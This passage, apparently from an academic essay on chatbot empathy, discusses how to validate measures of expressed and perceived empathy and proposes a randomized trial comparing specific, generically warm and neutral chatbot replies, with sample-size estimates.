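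observed correlation = u × r / √(1 − r² + u² × r²)

With half the usual spread, a correlation of 0.30 would shrink to about 0.16 even with perfect measures. With the single rater and the loneliness questionnaire above, it would fall to about 0.08, and a study would need more than 1,200 people to detect it. A trial as large as Fang and colleagues' could miss a correlation that small.

### When a valid score predicts no benefit

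A score could also measure expressed empathy well even if expressed empathy helps no one, just as a spelling test measures spelling whether or not good spellers earn more. Trained coders might reliably identify which replies convey understanding, even if those replies don't make anyone less lonely. On Cronbach and Meehl's account, a score's failure to predict an outcome counts against the measure only if the theory of the construct says the two should be related, and even then the theory may be wrong instead.

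Counts of therapists' reflections may be an example. Coders can identify reflections reliably, so the near-zero correlation with outcomes probably means that the number of reflections has little relation to outcomes, not that it was measured poorly.

Kumar and colleagues treat empathic communication as a skill separate from feeling empathy. In their coaching experiment, people's self-reported trait empathy was unrelated to how well they expressed empathy. After personal feedback from an AI coach, 21.6 per cent of participants improved by more than measurement error would explain, compared with 2.9 per cent of those without coaching. The coached participants encouraged their partners to say more, validated feelings more often and gave less advice.

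A measure of a skill should rise when people learn the skill, so the rise in scores after coaching supports their validity. The coach and the LLM judge used similar principles of good communication, so the coaching could have just taught people to do what the judge scores highly, but independent raters also preferred the kinds of conversation that scored higher. These findings do not show that anyone's wellbeing improved.

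The argument is sound for expressed empathy, provided that people claim only that the chatbot expresses it. A hospital could use such a score to check that its chatbot acknowledges patients' worries, but the score by itself would not show that patients will cope better. Perceived empathy is different because people usually care about it on the theory that feeling understood helps people open up or cope. If well-measured scores for feeling understood never predicted either outcome, researchers would have to doubt the scale or give up that part of the theory.

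### A trial that would test prediction

Researchers could test prediction by giving people chatbots that differ only in empathy and following them over time. The advice would have to stay the same. A model could write it first and then add one sentence of a fixed length, which would also avoid the factual errors that can follow from training a model to be warm. The mourner might receive one of three versions:

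| Version | Added sentence | Advice in every version |
|---|---|---|
| Specific | "Leaving the emails unread may be a way of still having something from him to read." | "You could ask a friend to sit with you while you open the first one." |
| Generic warmth | "I'm so sorry. It makes complete sense that this feels very heavy for you right now." | Same |
| Neutral | "Emails stay in your account until you delete them, and you can read them any time." | Same |

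All three added sentences have 16 words. Comparing the specific and generic versions would show whether understanding adds anything to warmth, and comparing the generic and neutral versions would show whether warmth has any effect by itself. The neutral version is plain but not dismissive, so assigning people to it is easier to justify than assigning them to a cold therapist. The trial should still exclude people in crisis and give every participant a way to reach human help.

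Participants would know that a chatbot was replying. They would report their distress, loneliness and social contact before the trial and, several times during the first two weeks, rate how understood they felt. Observers who didn't know the purpose of the versions would score the same conversations. After one and three months, the researchers would measure distress, loneliness and social contact again, along with dependence on the chatbot and how much people disclosed to it and to others. They should also record how long people spent talking to the chatbot, because an empathic one might comfort people in each conversation but also keep them talking to it for longer.

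Researchers would first check whether the specific version raised the empathy scores, since users may not notice the difference, as with Li and colleagues' exercise coaches. If the scores rose and people also fared better, the scores would have passed a demanding test. If only the scores rose, they might still describe the replies correctly, but a developer could not use them to promise a benefit.

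Researchers could also test whether people who felt more understood in the first two weeks did better later than others who used the same version and started with similar distress. This would test prediction more directly, but it would not prove that feeling understood caused the better outcomes, since hopeful people might both give higher ratings and recover faster. The randomized comparison avoids this problem only if researchers include everyone they assigned, even those who stop using the chatbot.

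If the effect were as small as that of training clinicians (a standardized difference of 0.18), a trial comparing two versions would need about 970 people, 485 in each group. Fang and colleagues recruited slightly more than 970, but a trial of all three versions would need about 1,455.
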